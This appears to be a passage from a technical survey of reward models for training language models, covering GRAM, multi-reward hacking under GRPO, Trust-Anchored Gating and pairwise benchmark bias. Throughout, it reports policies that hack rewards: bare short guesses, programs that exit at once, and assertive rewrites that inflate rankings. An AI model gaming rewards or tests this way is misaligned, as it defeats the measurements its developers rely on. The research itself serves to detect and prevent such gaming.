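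GRAM is a generative model with extra training. It first learns to write pairs of answers to a prompt, without information about which is better. It then learns from the preference labels with *label smoothing*, which sets the target at 90 percent for the correct letter and 10 percent for the other, instead of 100 and 0. These steps added five points on both unfamiliar tests without changing how many answers the model reads.

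The basic comparison changes two things, since the generative model also sees both answers. To help separate their effects, the second row of the table shows a model that still scores each answer alone but is trained with an additional text-generation loss. It closed more than half of the gap to the plain generative model on RewardBench and most of the gap on HHH-Alignment. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preserving the language model's general abilities rather than from comparing answers. The evidence is mixed, though, because adding this loss lowered accuracy with the smaller base model.

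Seeing both answers probably also helps, as it did for PaTaRM's generative judge. Training a generative model on the same Unified-Feedback data to score single answers would test this more cleanly. A model that scores single answers can also generalise better when trained on other kinds of label, as the two-head model did after its developers added ratings.

Wang and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of up to 244 sampled answers to each prompt. A separate reward model, trained on different preferences, served as a proxy for true quality. With the baseline reward models, the quality of the chosen answer began to fall beyond about 54 samples, because a larger set is more likely to contain an answer that exploits the reward model. GRAM largely avoided this decline.

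The same thing happened in training with PPO, where the reward for a new answer was its chance of beating the policy's most likely answer. With the baselines, the training reward rose while the outside score began to fall early, but with GRAM both rose. Some of those baselines were generative models that also compared answers, so comparison alone was not enough to prevent hacking, though the generative baselines generally outperformed the discriminative ones.

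Length explains almost none of GRAM's improvement. PPO with GRAM raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 4.6 to 12.6 percent, and its length-controlled win rate from 3.1 to 11.1 percent. Both gains are about eight points. If the policy had been winning by writing more, the length-controlled gain should have been much smaller. The discriminative model with the text-generation loss led to a win rate of only 5.3 percent, or 4.1 percent with length controlled.

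### When the easier reward takes over

A policy can also exploit the sum of two rewards, even if each is reasonable alone. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies a primary reward, such as one for a correct answer, and an auxiliary reward that is usually much easier to earn, such as one for a short answer.

Their mathematical model gives the policy a choice of behaviours on a single prompt. Suppose that it can guess or reason. A guess is always short, so it always earns the auxiliary reward, and with probability $\eta$ it is also correct. Reasoning earns both rewards with the same probability $\eta$. When it doesn't, it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$ and otherwise earns nothing. If the weights on the two rewards are $w_P$ and $w_A$, the average rewards are

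$$\text{guessing: } w_A + \eta\,w_P \qquad\quad \text{reasoning: } \eta\,(w_P + w_A) + (1-\eta)\,\rho\,w_P$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives

$$(1-\eta)\,(\rho\,w_P - w_A)$$

Reasoning therefore earns a higher average reward than guessing only if $w_A/w_P$ is below $\rho$. For example, if both weights are 1, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\rho$ is 0.9, guessing earns 1.10 on average and reasoning earns 1.01, even though reasoning is correct 91 percent of the time and guessing only 10 percent.

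Li and colleagues prove that when the two rewards have equal weights, GRPO's average update eventually makes the policy guess every time, even if it starts out reasoning far more often than guessing. The same holds for any formula that treats the two rewards alike and gives a higher score for earning one than for earning neither.

Lowering the auxiliary weight should help, but how low it must be depends on the algorithm. *Exact policy gradient* follows the average reward directly, without sampling or normalising a group, so its threshold is the ratio $\rho$ from the formula. Dr. GRPO has the same threshold, but GRPO's differs because it divides by the standard deviation. The table shows the largest safe value of $w_A/w_P$ in groups of eight when no answer can earn both rewards.

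| $\rho$ | Exact policy gradient and Dr. GRPO | GRPO, starting mostly with reasoning | GRPO, starting mostly with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none found |

Compared with the other algorithms, GRPO tolerates a larger auxiliary weight on easy prompts but a smaller one on hard prompts. On hard prompts, even an auxiliary weight one thousandth as large as the primary weight leads the policy to guess. Often none of the eight answers to a hard prompt is correct, so the only rewards in the group are 0 and $w_A$. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels $w_A$, and a single short guess among seven long wrong answers gets an advantage of +2.65 whether $w_A$ is 0.5 or 0.001. Since training data usually includes some hard prompts, no single weight is safe across the whole dataset.

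The researchers tested this on mathematics problems with two auxiliary rewards, one for an answer under 200 tokens and one for a negative final answer. The second reward imitates a faulty checker, since only about 5 percent of the problems have a negative solution. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each policy solved at least once in four attempts.

| Training reward | Short answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Short answers, Qwen3-4B | Negative answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answers, Qwen3-4B |
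|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Each reward normalised first (MO-GRPO) | 15.1 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

With equal weights and a reward for brevity, both models learned to give a bare guess of about nine tokens. A weight of 0.1 on negative answers was safe for the larger model but not for the smaller one. Normalising each reward first also failed, because it cannot make a short wrong answer worthless.

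Similar failures occurred in programming. Li and colleagues added a reward for programs that finish within 3 milliseconds, though no correct program in their data could run that fast. Qwen3-1.7B learned to write programs that exit immediately, and the share of problems it solved fell from 32.5 percent to zero.

These tests are severe because the auxiliary rewards were all-or-nothing and very easy to earn, and most runs had no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In the mathematics experiments, a small penalty didn't prevent the collapse and a large one stopped the policy from learning. In the GDPO experiments, by contrast, a limit of 4,000 tokens lowered accuracy on AIME problems by only a few points, probably because the policy could often solve the problem within that limit.

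Li and colleagues' defence, *Trust-Anchored Gating*, pays the auxiliary reward only when an answer has earned the primary one:

$$R = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1 + \lambda}$$

The "anchor" in the name is a trusted reward, not a reference answer. With $\lambda$ at 1, the reward is 0 for a wrong answer of any length, 0.5 for a long correct answer, and 1 for a short correct answer. The method kept accuracy within about five points of the accuracy achieved by training on correctness alone, and it shortened answers by 33 percent with the smaller model and 44 percent with the larger one.

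The partial reward for long correct answers seems to matter. When only answers that were both short and correct were rewarded, the policy went back to guessing, perhaps because it could rarely solve a problem briefly except by luck.

To choose which reward to trust, the developer trains briefly on each one alone and picks the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. The idea is that exploiting a reward usually requires behaviour the original policy almost never shows. In every test, this method picked the correctness reward, and the auxiliary reward moved the policy 2.8 to 23 times as far. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change in the policy doesn't prove a reward is sound.

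None of these experiments uses pairwise rewards, so applying their findings to win rates and absolute scores is an inference. The closest parallel is a reward that adds a win rate to a pass-or-fail check. If every answer to a hard prompt fails the check, some answers still win their comparisons, and GRPO gives those wins full-sized advantages however small the win rate's weight in the reward. If the judge favours confident answers, the policy learns to give wrong answers confidently.

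The parallel is imperfect because win rates within a group always average one half, so a policy can't raise that average the way it can earn the brevity reward on every answer. Gating would also discard wins among failed answers, which may be useful because a good judge should prefer a solution with one small slip to one that makes no sense. Gating therefore seems best suited to cases where nothing can make up for failing the check, such as when a program doesn't run. It makes less sense when the score and the comparison are imperfect measures of the same quality.

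### Benchmarks that use comparisons

Many benchmarks use a language model to compare a policy's answers with reference answers. Training on pairwise rewards optimises a policy for a similar comparison, so it may score well because it has learned what wins comparisons, even if its answers are no better.

Tripathi and colleagues showed that rankings based on pairwise comparisons are easy to manipulate. They took the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and had another model rewrite their answers in a more assertive tone. The models rose sharply in the pairwise ranking, but a ranking based on absolute scores changed much less. Length-controlled win rates correct for a bias towards longer answers, but not for biases towards confidence or flattery.

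The gains in the MatrixReward experiments were mostly on benchmarks of this kind, and they could come from the format or from the preferences of the one model that judged both training and evaluation. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one policy on scores and another on comparisons, then have an outside judge evaluate both policies in both formats. If the policy trained on comparisons did better only when the outside judge compared answers, the format would explain the gains.

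The RRC experiments come fairly close to this design, and the policy trained on comparisons did better in both formats. Pref-GRPO's gains also held when Gemini judged single images. The benchmark's format therefore can't explain every gain from pairwise training, though it may exaggerate some.

Using a different judge doesn't remove the problem if that judge also compares answers. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), trained judges picked the best of eight answers through a tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with Arena-Hard's reference answers. Answers chosen by the new type of judge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those chosen by a judge trained with GRPO. Claude was independent of the judges, but it might share their bias towards whatever stands out when two answers appear together.

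Human evaluations would help most, but the available ones are small. Jia and colleagues compared BRPO with GRPO on only 166 prompts, and most comparisons ended in ties. Evaluators slightly preferred BRPO overall. If the true preference is that large and ties remain as common, a study would need about 600 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 5 percent significance level.
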